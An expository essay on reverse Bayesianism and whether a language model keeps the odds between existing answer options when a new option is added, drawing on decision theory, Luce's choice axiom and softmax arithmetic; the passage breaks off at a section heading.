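# Do a language model's odds between known options hold when a new option is added? Testing reverse Bayesianism

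## What reverse Bayesianism predicts, and what adding an option to a prompt tests

Reverse Bayesianism is a rule from decision theory for someone who discovers a possibility they had overlooked. They may give the new possibility as much probability as it seems to deserve, but they must keep the same odds among the possibilities they were already considering. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named the rule, and economists and philosophers have argued over it since. A simple way to try to test the rule on a language model is to ask a multiple-choice question, record the probability of each answer, add an answer, and ask again. Whether this tests reverse Bayesianism depends on what the probabilities represent and whether the model had overlooked anything.

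Suppose a model is asked why a car will not start. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a flat battery (A) and 0.3 to an empty tank (B), which leaves 0.1 for "something else". The question is then repeated with a faulty starter motor (C) on the list. If the model gives C 0.2, the probabilities of the other answers must fall by a total of 0.2.

| Where C's 0.2 comes from | A | B | C | Something else | Odds of A to B | Shift in log-odds |
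|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C appears | 0.60 | 0.30 | – | 0.10 | 2 to 1 | – |
| A fifth of everything | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.08 from "something else", 0.08 from A, 0.04 from B | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2 to 1 | 0 |
| Equal amounts from A and B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.5 to 1 | +0.22 |
| All from A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.33 to 1 | −0.41 |
| All from B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 6 to 1 | +1.10 |

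Only the rows that still have odds of 2 to 1 satisfy the rule. Taking equal amounts from A and B breaks the rule, because B loses a third of its probability and A only a sixth. In the last row, A stays at exactly 0.60 while the odds triple, so measuring A alone would miss the change.

The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B), measured in nats. Doubling the odds and halving them are shifts of the same size on this scale, about 0.69 nats, which is not true of raw ratios. For example, if a question has only two answers and one has a probability of 0.60, a shift of 0.3 nats moves that probability to about 0.67 or 0.53, and a shift of 1 nat moves it to about 0.80 or 0.36.

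### Why ordinary conditioning does not cover the case

Bayesians already have a rule for learning, called conditioning or conditionalisation. When a person learns that A is true, their new probability for any B should equal their old conditional probability P(B | A), which is P(A and B)/P(A). In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson split this rule into two requirements. Certainty requires that A now has probability 1, and Rigidity requires that probabilities conditional on A do not change. Together they make the rule conservative, because the person changes only what the new information bears on.

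Conditioning removes options and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. If a mechanic rules out "something else" as the problem with the car, the probability of a flat battery rises from 0.60 to 0.67 and that of an empty tank from 0.30 to 0.33, so the odds between them are still 2 to 1.

Conditioning cannot add a new possibility, because before anyone thought of the starter motor, neither P(C) nor any conditional probability involving C existed. Including C from the start with probability zero does not help, since conditioning never raises a probability above zero. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) points out that zero also misdescribes the person's state of mind. Someone who gives an event probability zero is certain that it will not happen and would bet everything on that, whereas someone unaware of the event has no view on whether it will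 happen or not.

Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before. It changes the set of possibilities to which probabilities are assigned, so it needs its own update rule.

### Karni and Vierø's theory

Such a rule is the main result of *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013). Most decision theories start from a given list of states of the world. Karni and Vierø instead construct the list from the acts open to a person and the consequences those acts can have. Each state specifies which consequence every act would have.

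Suppose the stranded driver has two possible acts, jump-starting the car and adding petrol, and each has two possible consequences, the engine starting or staying dead. There are then four states: both remedies work, only the jump-start works, only the petrol works, or neither works. In general, *m* acts and *n* consequences give *n* to the power *m* states. Three sorts of discovery can expand or change this list.

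- **New consequences.** The driver learns that the engine might catch fire. With three consequences and two acts there are nine states, the original four and five new ones beside them. Karni and Vierø give the example of Columbus, who could weigh up shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but not the discovery of a new continent.
- **New acts.** The driver learns that one can push-start a car. Now there are eight states, and each of the old four has split in two, depending on whether a push would work. The historical example is the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in 1942. People had long known about electricity and explosions, and what they gained was a new way of producing them.
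- **New links between acts and consequences.** The driver had thought it impossible that both remedies would work, and finds out that it can happen. This state was on the list all along with probability zero. In Panama, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, without realising that they were breeding the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever.

Karni and Vierø count only the discovery of new consequences or new acts as growing awareness in the strict sense. They exclude the discovery of a new link between an act and a consequence, because it leads a person to treat as possible a state they could already conceive of but had dismissed.

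The axioms concern preferences, and the probabilities are derived from them. Five standard axioms make the person an ordinary expected-utility maximiser at each level of awareness, and further axioms link the levels. Under *invariant risk preferences*, a person who prefers one lottery over familiar prizes to another still prefers it after the discovery. *Awareness consistency* applies to new consequences. If two acts differ only in old states, the discovery does not change which of them the person prefers. *Projection consistency* is the parallel requirement for new acts, with the group of finer states replacing the old state that split into them.

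It is not hard to see how these produce a constant ratio. Compare two acts that agree in every new state. Their expected utilities contain the same terms for those states, and the terms cancel. What remains is a comparison over the old states, weighted by the new probabilities. By awareness consistency this comparison must come out as it did before, for every such pair of acts. Expected-utility theory allows only one set of probabilities to fit a given set of preferences, so the new probabilities of the old states, rescaled to sum to one, must equal the old probabilities. If *w* is the total probability of the new states, then for each old state *s*

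P+(s) = (1 − w) × P(s)

where P is the probability before the discovery and P+ the probability after it. Dividing this equation for one state by the same equation for another removes the factor 1 − w and leaves the ratio intact. With w = 0.2 it yields the second row of the table above. The name also makes sense at this point: condition P+ on the old states, and P comes back. The discovery is a Bayesian update run in reverse.

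The theory does not fix *w*. Karni and Vierø admit this and reply that Bayesian theory does not fix the prior either. C's own probability therefore cannot violate the rule, whether the starter motor gets 0.02 or 0.7, so a test can only check whether the odds between A and B hold.

Outside Karni and Vierø's framework of acts and consequences, the rule has a more general form, which Steele and Stefánsson state as

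P+(A)/P+(B) = P(A)/P(B)

for any two old propositions that exclude each other and had positive probability. They restrict it to basic propositions, ones without "not", "and" or "or" in them, and the restriction matters. Apply the formula to A and not-A, and A would have to keep exactly the probability it had, so a possibility outside both A and B could never take anything from A. Steele and Stefánsson go on to deny that the rule binds every rational person in every case, which is the subject of the next section.

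### Expansion, refinement and the catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson use a film example to explain the two ways awareness can grow. A person who does not know which film is showing considers two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy. If it then occurs to them that the film might be a drama, their awareness grows by *expansion*, which adds a new possibility to the old ones. If it occurs to them that the French or German might be easy or hard to follow, their awareness grows by *refinement*, which splits the old possibilities into finer ones. If German was twice as likely as French before either discovery, it remains twice as likely afterwards under reverse Bayesianism.

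In a refinement, new awareness splits each known possibility into finer cases, and the rule applies to the sums of their probabilities. In Schipper's example, a person gives proposition p probability 2/3 and not-p 1/3, then becomes aware of a second proposition, q. The person can now give 3/6 to p with q and 1/6 to each of the other three combinations. The two p cases add up to 4/6 and the two not-p cases to 2/6, so the odds are still 2 to 1. Many other assignments also keep these odds.

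A catch-all such as "something else" makes the two harder to tell apart. Read literally, it already includes the starter motor, so naming C only splits it. C could then take at most 0.1, the whole of the catch-all, and A and B would not move. A model that gives C 0.2 had given the unlisted answers too little probability. Whether that violates reverse Bayesianism depends on whether "something else" counts as one of the old propositions. Under the restriction to basic propositions it does not, because it is a negation ("neither A nor B"). It also covers less each time another answer is listed. A test should therefore measure the odds between two named options, not between a named option and the catch-all.

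De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* treats all awareness growth as refinement, in which a person becomes better able to tell possibilities apart, and argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle it without amendment. Many philosophers disagree because they regard catch-all propositions as defective.

However, a catch-all can preserve the odds between known options. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies people who draw objects from a source they know little about and who expect surprises. The oldest rule for such predictions is De Morgan's, from 1838. After T draws, a colour seen n times has probability n/(T + 1) of coming next, and a colour never seen before has probability 1/(T + 1). Nine draws with six red balls and three blue ones give 0.6 for red, 0.3 for blue and 0.1 for something new. If the tenth ball is green, the probabilities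 become 6/11 for red, 3/11 for blue, 1/11 for green and 1/11 for yet another colour. Red and blue are both slightly less likely than before, but the odds between them are still 2 to 1. Schipper shows that De Morgan's rule and two better-known generalisations satisfy reverse Bayesianism, while some other reasonable-looking rules do not. De Morgan's rule and its generalisations also give the new colour a definite probability, which Karni and Vierø leave open.

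### Luce's choice axiom

Psychologists and economists arrived at the same constant ratio from another direction. R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option *i* has a positive strength v_i, whatever the other options are, and that the probability of choosing it from a set S is its share of the total:

P(i given S) = v_i / (sum of v_j over all j in S)

For two options in the same set, the sum cancels and P(A)/P(B) = v_A/v_B. The ratio doesn't depend on any other option, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 reproduce the probabilities in the car example before the starter motor is added. Adding C with a strength of 2.5 raises the total from 10 to 12.5 and gives 0.48, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.20, the same probabilities as Karni and Vierø's formula gives with w = 0.2.

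Luce's axiom relates choices from larger and smaller sets, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) set out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. The probability of choosing A from a large set equals the probability of choosing A from a smaller set inside it, times the probability that the choice from the large set falls in the smaller one. When the smaller set is {A, B}, dividing the equation for A by the equation for B cancels the common factor, so the odds between A and B are the same in both sets. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm also note that setting u = ln v turns the rule into the logit model of economics, also called softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities.

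The two rules have the same formula but can disagree. The simplest case is a clone, an added option that means the same as an existing one, such as "no petrol" added to a list that already includes "empty tank". Under Luce's rule with equal strengths for the two wordings, the strengths are 6, 3, 3 and 1, and the flat battery falls from 0.60 to 0.46 because its rival now appears twice. Under reverse Bayesianism, the clone is not a discovery, so the flat battery should stay at 0.60 and the two wordings should share 0.30. If they share it equally, the odds of "flat battery" to "empty tank" rise from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, which is sensible even though it violates IIA. Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce in 1960, and transport economists know it as the red bus/blue bus problem. A test of reverse Bayesianism therefore has to compare possibilities, which means adding up the probabilities of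 the wordings first when the list contains a clone.

### Belief, preference and readout

Luce's probabilities are frequencies of choice, while those in Karni and Vierø are degrees of belief. A language model returns a number for each option, and a change in the ratio between two of these numbers may have any of three causes.

*Belief* is the model's probability that an option is true. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, deliberately uses the word only for the probability estimates about the world that a researcher elicits from a model. That is enough here because the ratio rule requires only numbers that represent how likely things are.

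*Preference* is about which option is better. A model asked a hundred times to pick a laptop or a job candidate may pick one option 60 times and another 30. These frequencies aren't estimates of the probability that something is true, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't directly apply to them. The person in Karni and Vierø's theory ranks the acts and takes the best, so there is no 2 to 1 split to preserve, and Karni and Vierø note that a newly discovered consequence can change the ranking. However, the theory does rest on an axiom of invariant risk preferences. If a model reliably prefers one lottery with known prizes and odds to another, and reverses that preference when a third is added, the reversal counts against the axiom, but a drift from 60 picks to 55 does not.

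A *readout* is a procedure that turns the model's state into a number. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) includes three readouts of belief: the confidence the model states in words, the probability of the answer's tokens, and the share of repeated samples that give the answer. These readouts may react differently to a longer list of options.

The best evidence that readout matters comes from *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026). The researchers tested Jev, a decision model, which reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. When they gave Jev all the options in one list, adding an option shifted the log-odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by 0.20 to 0.52 nats (root-mean-square, corrected for noise). When they instead asked Jev a separate yes/no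 question about each option, the ratio of the "yes" probabilities moved by less than 0.02. If adding an option had changed Jev's belief about the text, the change should probably have shown up both ways. However, the yes/no scores picked the right answer less often, so we cannot simply treat them as Jev's true beliefs.

How closely a test of IIA approximates a test of reverse Bayesianism depends on the task. In classification, the options are rival hypotheses. A customer's message to a bank has one correct label, and the probability of "lost card" is the model's probability that the message is about a lost card. Except in cases involving clones, IIA and reverse Bayesianism then require nearly the same thing. When the options are products, portfolios or candidates, a failure of IIA is evidence about the model's choices, and we need a further argument to conclude anything about its beliefs.

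### Listing an option and becoming aware of it

Even in classification, the test differs from the theory. Schipper defines unawareness as a lack of conception, not a lack of information. An unaware person cannot think of the thing at all, although they may suspect that there are things they cannot think of. A language model trained on a large part of the written record hardly fits that description for starter motors, because it could have named the starter motor unprompted before anyone put it on a list. Adding C to the prompt changes the permitted answers and perhaps draws attention to C, but it does not give the model a new concept.

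The ratio test still has a point, because a model that knew about C all along should usually keep the odds too. It would do so by ordinary conditioning, without any growth in awareness. Let Q be the model's probabilities over every cause it can think of. A question that lists only A and B implies that one of them is right, so a coherent answer gives A the probability Q(A)/(Q(A) + Q(B)). Adding C to the list weakens that premise to one of the three being right, and A gets Q(A)/(Q(A) + Q(B) + Q(C)). The odds of A to B are Q(A)/Q(B) in both cases.

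A stable ratio in a prompt test is therefore not evidence for reverse Bayesianism in particular, since any consistent Bayesian would keep the ratio stable. An unstable ratio is more informative because it violates a requirement that conditioning already imposes. If a model's ratio shifts when the added option is one it already knows, there is little reason to expect the ratio to hold when the option is new to it.

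All this assumes that the list carries no further information, but often it does. If a mechanic adds "faulty starter motor" after hearing a click, the addition is a clue that may favour the flat battery over the empty tank. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a more general rule for such cases, in which a person becomes aware of something and conditions on evidence in the same step. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case where the evidence rules nothing out.

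### What researchers have tested so far

As of early December 2026, no study appears to mention both reverse Bayesianism and language models. Research on Bayesian reasoning in these models is mostly about how they update on new evidence. *BASIL* elicits a model's prior, its posterior and the likelihoods that should connect them, to test how sycophancy affects the update. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives LLM agents a fixed set of hypotheses and a series of experimental results, and compares their probabilities with the exact Bayesian answer. It never adds a hypothesis to the set, so it doesn't test how a new one would affect the odds among the old ones.

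The most closely related studies test IIA in decision models. Rajput and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to Jev. They measured the log-odds between two labels before and after adding a third to the list, which is the measure a test of reverse Bayesianism would need, although they cite Luce and never mention Karni and Vierø. Every kind of option they added changed the log-odds by more than the model's run-to-run noise. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of how a decision model's answers depend on the number of options, finds that IIA fails for both models it covers.

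## When a rational reasoner's odds should move

A shift in a model's odds is a mistake only if the odds should have stayed the same. Ordinary evidence often changes odds. Steele and Stefánsson argue that merely thinking of a new possibility can too, and that reverse Bayesianism is therefore not a general requirement of rationality. They give three counterexamples. A counterexample needs only a new possibility that bears on the comparison between two old ones.

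### Relativity, a surprise party and a cinema owner

Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered the special theory of relativity, but they could still ask whether a moving investigator would measure the same speed of light as a stationary one. Once Einstein proposed the theory, it was highly relevant to the answer. Steele and Stefánsson give no figures, so the ones here are made up. Suppose a physicist gives "same speed" a probability of 0.1 and "different speeds" 0.9, then hears of relativity and gives it 0.5. All of that 0.5 goes to "same speed", because relativity implies it. If the older theories keep the remaining 0.5 and split it as before, "same speed" ends up with 0.55 and "different speeds" with 0.45. The odds have moved from 1:9 to 11:9. This isn't the cleanest of the three examples, because physicists also had experiments and arguments for accepting relativity, which are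 ordinary evidence.

In the next example, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may have been planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him, and he begins to doubt the affair.

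Bayes' theorem shows what has changed. Suppose that before that evening he thought friendship was 20 times as likely as an affair. He gives a secret visit a probability of 0.5 if there is an affair and 0.005 if there is not, because he can't think why friends would meet in secret. The odds of affair to friendship are then 1/20 × 0.5/0.005, or 5 to 1. Once he thinks of the party, he sees why friends might meet in secret, so he raises 0.005 to 0.05, and the odds fall to 1 to 2. They fall without new evidence because he had underrated how well friendship could explain what he saw.

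Both of these examples involve expansion. The third challenges the rule for refinement, which might seem safer because no new possibility takes probability from the old ones. It returns to the film example, when the person realises that the language might be easy or hard to follow. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so easy language (low difficulty) seems much more likely, and the person associates easy language with thrillers.

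Suppose thriller and comedy start even. After the person has considered difficulty, P(low) = 0.8, P(thriller given low) = 0.7 and P(thriller given high) = 0.3. Then

P(thriller) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

and the odds of thriller to comedy are 0.62/0.38, about 1.63, a shift of 0.49 nats. The shift needs both parts of the story. If easy and hard language were equally likely, thriller would stay at 0.5. If difficulty had no connection with genre, the owner's taste for easy films would not matter.

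### Can the rule be saved?

One defence is that the discovery replaces the old propositions with new ones, so there are no old odds to preserve. On this view, "The speed of light is the same for every investigator" expresses one proposition before relativity and a different one afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc. If the aim is to describe how things look to the person, it is more natural to say that the physicist has changed their mind about the same claim. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, warns against this defence for another reason. If every gain in awareness produces a new set of propositions, reverse Bayesianism has no content left.

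Another defence, aimed at the cinema case, is that the person reasoned sloppily. They already knew what the owner was like, so they should have expected a simple film, and hence a thriller, from the start. Steele and Stefánsson agree that the person had most of what they needed. But the person had not thought of a film's language as easy or hard, and without that idea they could not connect the owner to the genre.

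Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives the same answer with a multiple-choice question. Jill, a contestant on a quiz show, has to say in which period Offa of Mercia ruled. She has no idea, so she assigns probabilities by the length of each period between AD 1 and 2000: 0.375 for Antiquity, 0.325 for the Middle Ages, 0.20 for the Early Modern Period and 0.10 for the Modern Period. She phones a historian friend, who doesn't know either but mentions the distinction between the early, high and late Middle Ages. Jill realises that the Middle Ages began earlier than she had thought, say in 500 instead of 750. She raises her probability for the Middle Ages to 0.45 and lowers her probability for Antiquity to 0.25.

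The odds of the Middle Ages to the Modern Period rise from 3.25 to 4.5, while the odds of the Early Modern Period to the Modern Period stay at 2. So one discovery can rightly change the odds between one pair of options without changing the odds between another. Romanovskiy denies that Jill was careless, because she could not have noticed her error before she heard the distinction. That seems right, but her friend arguably gave her some information about dates as well as a new distinction.

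This suggests a third defence, which splits the episode into two steps. First the person's awareness grows and the odds hold. Then the person learns something separate, which changes the odds. The cinema figures fit this well. The person could first give easy and hard language 0.5 each, which leaves thriller at 0.5. They could then remember the owner and raise easy language to 0.8, which takes thriller to 0.62.

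Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps to justify the second. The person has known about the owner all along, so the extra learning would be spontaneous and hard to explain. Mahtani has a more technical objection to one version of the defence, in which the new possibility enters with probability zero and gains probability later. The second step can't be conditioning, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. Romanovskiy has similar doubts but would welcome a two-step theory if someone worked out the second step.

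Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also proposes two stages, but divides them differently. The person first revises what they are aware of and then extends their beliefs to cover it. Reverse Bayesianism is a proposal about the extension, and Roussos argues that no one can state it properly without a theory of the revision.

The argument is not settled. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, finds no satisfactory account of the matter among epistemologists, and Schipper lists respectable defenders of the rule as well as critics. Even if the two-step defence is right, a shift in the odds during an experiment could be reasonable, because the experimenter measures them once C is on the list, and both steps may have happened by then.

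### Where the rule is most plausible

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in the narrower settings its advocates had in mind. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a newly discovered consequence creates states that are incompatible with all the old ones. Philosophers who defend the rule have likewise focused on rival scientific theories, of which at most one can be true. More generally, Steele and Stefánsson expect the ratio to hold when the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the pair, as drama is to German and French.

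They also consider a weaker rule, *Awareness Rigidity*, which says that probabilities should stay the same conditional on one of the previously known possibilities being true. The physicist above obeys it, because "same speed" still has a probability of 0.1 given that one of the older theories is true, even though its overall probability has risen to 0.55. But the rule doesn't help with the cinema. Every easy or hard film is still a thriller or a comedy, so the previously known possibilities cover every case, and the weaker rule would also keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5. They leave open whether it can ever be rational to break the weaker rule in an expansion.

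Reverse Bayesianism seems more likely to hold for a multiple-choice question with exactly one right answer. If the new option C excludes both A and B, it cannot add probability to either of them the way relativity added probability to "same speed". None of the three counterexamples has this form.

Exclusion is not enough. Mahtani describes two cases that have the same formal structure but differ in which odds should stay fixed. In one, a guest in a shared flat hears singing from the shower and thinks it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest knows of. The guest then realizes there might be another tenant. In the other, someone about to toss a fair ten-pence coin expects either heads or a lion, because they think every such coin has a lion on the tails side. They then become aware that some have Stonehenge there instead. The table gives the new possibility an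 illustrative probability of 0.10 in both cases.

| Case | First old option | Second old option | New option | Odds between the old options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, before | Landlord 0.50 | Bob 0.50 | – | 1 to 1 |
| Singer, after | Landlord 0.45 | Bob 0.45 | Other tenant 0.10 | 1 to 1 |
| Coin, before | Heads 0.50 | Lion 0.50 | – | 1 to 1 |
| Coin, after | Heads 0.50 | Lion 0.40 | Stonehenge 0.10 | 1.25 to 1 |

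The second tenant takes probability from both the landlord and Bob. Stonehenge should take it only from the lion, because a new design on the tails side does not make a fair coin less likely to land heads. In both cases, though, the three options exclude one another. An earlier version of Steele and Stefánsson's work, which Mahtani discusses, tried to define evidential irrelevance formally. A discovery counted as irrelevant to A against B if it excluded both, or if the odds given the discovery were the same as the old odds. The coin case passes that test, but keeping the old odds between heads and the lion is still wrong, and a reasoner has to know something about coins to see that heads must stay at 0.50.

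Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes to possibilities they are not consciously considering, and that these attitudes help determine what happens to the odds. For example, a first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend of the household would be astonished, even if neither had thought of the possibility. This account fits a language model that already knew of the added option.

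### Adding a conditioning step

*Unforeseen Evidence* turns the two-step idea into a precise rule, which Piermont calls *extended Bayesianism*. The person first extends the old probabilities to the finer possibilities without changing any of the old totals. They then condition on what they have learned, even if they could not have described it beforehand.

In Piermont's example, a patient may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor says that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2. Suppose the patient had split C's probability evenly, giving each variant 1/8. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 7/8, gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. The odds of A to B are still 2:1. The odds of A to C rightly double, from 2:1 to 4:1, because the tests ruled out one variant of C.

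The odds between two old possibilities must stay the same if the evidence rules out no part of either. If it rules out part of only one, the odds can move only in favour of the other. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) similarly relax the original theory by letting the discovery of a new consequence rule out some of the old states.

The shift in the cinema case still violates extended Bayesianism. All four combinations of genre and difficulty remain possible, so conditioning changes nothing and the probability of a thriller has to stay at 0.5. But if the owner announced that tonight's film was easy to follow, the rule would allow almost any shift, because the old probabilities contain no information about how difficulty and genre are related. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift.

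Piermont also accepts that the mere existence of a concept can be evidence. A card player thinks his opponent is irrational, because her moves make no sense under the rules he knows. He then discovers that the game has two variants. He learns nothing about the rules of either, but he now thinks it much more likely that she is playing rationally by rules he doesn't know.

A reasonable person can also appear to violate reverse Bayesianism. Schipper imagines someone who is slightly unsure of their own probabilities and always acts on the version they trust most. Say they give a weight of 0.9 to "A and B are equally likely" and 0.1 to "A is twice as likely as B". When they become aware of something new, they see ten equally plausible ways to extend the first view, each with a weight of 0.09, and only one way to extend the second, which keeps its full 0.1. The second view is now the most trusted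 version, so the odds of A to B jump from 1:1 to 2:1, even though every step obeyed reverse Bayesianism. The odds would not have changed if the person had averaged over all the versions instead of picking one.

### Choosing an option to add

For an experiment, the added option C must favour neither A nor B, and this has to be true of the act of naming C as well as of C itself. When C is a rival answer and not a finer version of A or B, Bayes' theorem gives the effect of naming it:

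new odds of A to B = old odds × P(C is named given A) / P(C is named given B)

The odds should hold only if the last fraction is 1, that is, if whoever wrote the list would have been equally likely to include C whether A or B was true.

Dengue fever would be a bad option to add to a question about a patient with fever, chills and a headache, where A is malaria, B is influenza and travel is not mentioned. It passes the test of exclusion because it is a different disease from both, but it is a mosquito-borne infection found mostly in the tropics. A doctor who lists it has probably heard that the patient has been somewhere warm, which favours malaria. If doctors were six times as likely to list dengue for a patient with malaria as for one with influenza, malaria-to-influenza odds of 1 to 12 should become 1 to 2, a shift of 1.8 nats. A model that made this shift would be reasoning well.

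A kidney infection would be a much better option to add. It can cause the same symptoms, it is not a kind of malaria or influenza, and people get it everywhere, so naming it gives no hint about travel. It may not be perfectly neutral, since a doctor might be less likely to list it for a patient who was also coughing, but any shift in the odds it justified should be small.

An experimenter can also remove a hint through the wording of the question. The experimenter could draw the extra option at random from a long list of causes of fever and tell the model so, which would make the fraction 1 by design. Or the question could state from the start that the patient came back from Ghana last week, so that adding "dengue" would provide far less new information.

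## Where the arithmetic of a language model fixes the odds, and where it does not

An experimenter can introduce a neutral option to a language model in several ways, such as permitting one more answer to an unchanged question, adding a new word to the model's vocabulary, writing the option into the prompt, or training the model to give it. Permitting an answer or adding a word does not change the odds between A and B, because of how the model turns scores into probabilities. Writing the option into the prompt may change those odds, and training usually does.

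### Permitting one more answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit *z*, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / (sum of exp(z_j/T) over all permitted tokens j)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. As in Luce's rule, the shared sum cancels:

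P(A)/P(B) = exp((z_A − z_B)/T)

Suppose a model has to output one word to explain why a car will not start. "Battery" has a logit of 2.48, "petrol" 1.79 and "starter" 1.61, so the exponentials of these logits are about 12, 6 and 5. The exponentials of all the other tokens' logits add up to 27, and T is 1.

| Permitted answers | Battery | Petrol | Starter | Everything else | Odds of battery to petrol |
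|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 2 to 1 |
| Battery, petrol | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | – | 2 to 1 |
| Battery, petrol, starter | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | – | 2 to 1 |

A language model usually leaves some probability on text that is not among the options, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) points out and the top row illustrates. Software can remove this probability by masking, which sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity so that its exponential is zero. This amounts to conditioning on the answer being permitted. Unmasking "starter" cannot change the odds of "battery" to "petrol", whatever probabilities the model assigns, so an experiment that adds options this way will always find that the odds hold and cannot test reverse Bayesianism.

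The temperature has to stay the same, though. Raising T from 1 to 1.25 multiplies every log-odds by 0.8, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 1.74 to 1 and odds of 9 to 1 into 5.8 to 1. The temperature can change without the experimenter doing anything, because one of the two models in *Rigel-Ladon* has a stored temperature that changes when the list grows from ten options to eleven. The odds computed from that model's probabilities would change at that point even if the logits did not.

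The odds are less certain to hold when answers have more than one token. Suppose the permitted answers are "faulty battery" and "empty tank". The model gives "faulty" a probability of 0.4 as the first word and "empty" 0.2. After "faulty", it gives "battery" 0.75 and "starter" 0.25, and after "empty", it gives "tank" 1. The whole answers then have probabilities of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Permitting "faulty starter" as well changes neither probability.

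But if the software masks and rescales at every word, "battery" is at first the only permitted word after "faulty" and has probability 1. The odds of "faulty battery" to "empty tank" are then 2 to 1. Once "faulty starter" is also permitted, "battery" drops back to 0.75 and the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, a shift of −0.29 nats in log odds with every logit unchanged. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) describes a method for using ordinary language models as decision models and gives a formula for each procedure. The method rescales word by word only in training, and scores whole answers when the model is used.

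### Adding a word to the vocabulary

A model's vocabulary can also grow. Each word in it has an embedding, a list of numbers, and the word's logit is the product of that embedding with the model's internal summary of the text so far. A new word needs a new embedding, but the old embeddings and the summary stay as they were, so the old logits do too. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, works out the effect on each old word:

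new probability = old probability × 1/(1 + exp(z_new)/Z)

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the old logits. The factor is the same for every old word, and it equals 1 − w, where *w* is the new word's probability. This is Karni and Vierø's formula exactly. Without any training, the model has carried out a reverse Bayesian update.

An update that preserves the odds between the old words may still be terrible. Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the standard software's default of setting new embeddings close to zero. Asked to continue a sentence about why dogs are great, the model repeatedly wrote "Aragorn" and "Frodo". An embedding near zero gives a logit near zero, and GPT-2's other logits happened to be large and negative. If the old logits are around −20, the exponential of the new one is hundreds of millions of times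 larger than the exponential of any old one, so the new word takes nearly all the probability and the model almost never produces the old words.

Hewitt's remedy is to start the new word's embedding at the average of the existing embeddings. Its logit is then the average of the old logits. Since the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, exp(z_new) is at most Z/n for a vocabulary of *n* words. The new word's probability is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), about 1 in 50,000 for GPT-2. Both starting points satisfy reverse Bayesianism, because it does not fix *w*.

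The guarantee covers only text that does not yet contain the new word. Once "Frodo" appears in the input, its untrained embedding feeds into the model's summary, and every logit can change. The new token also doesn't add a new option, since GPT-2 could already write "Frodo" as "F", "ro" and "do". It is a clone, a second spelling of an existing option, so the odds of "Frodo" to any other name rise when we add up both spellings.

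### Writing the option into the prompt

Most experiments add the option to the text the model reads. Softmax still works as before, but the model now computes every logit from a different input. If z′ is a logit after the change, the log-odds of A to B shift by

((z′_A − z_A) − (z′_B − z_B))/T

The odds between A and B hold only if adding C to the list changes both logits by the same amount. At temperature 1, odds of 2 to 1 stay the same if adding C lowers both logits by 0.3, but fall to 1.48 to 1 if it lowers only A's by that amount.

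In Laya, an open decision model, the options can affect one another's scores. Brom and Weigang describe Laya as taking the question, all the options and the text as one sequence, with a marker in front of each option. Every position in the sequence can draw on every other, so the vector at A's marker reflects the presence of C. A small network then turns each marker's vector into a score. Li and Wagle's method uses models that process text from left to right. When C comes last in the list, it cannot change how such a model processes the words of A and B, but the model produces its answer only after processing the whole list, so C can still affect their scores.

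Training may push a model towards stable odds even though its design does not require them. Laya's training includes proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a model that reports the true probabilities. If each training list contained exactly one right answer and its choice of options gave no hints, the best-scoring probabilities would keep the odds between any two options the same in every list. A model that learned this perfectly would pass the ratio test, but how close real models come has to be measured.

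### Teaching the option by training

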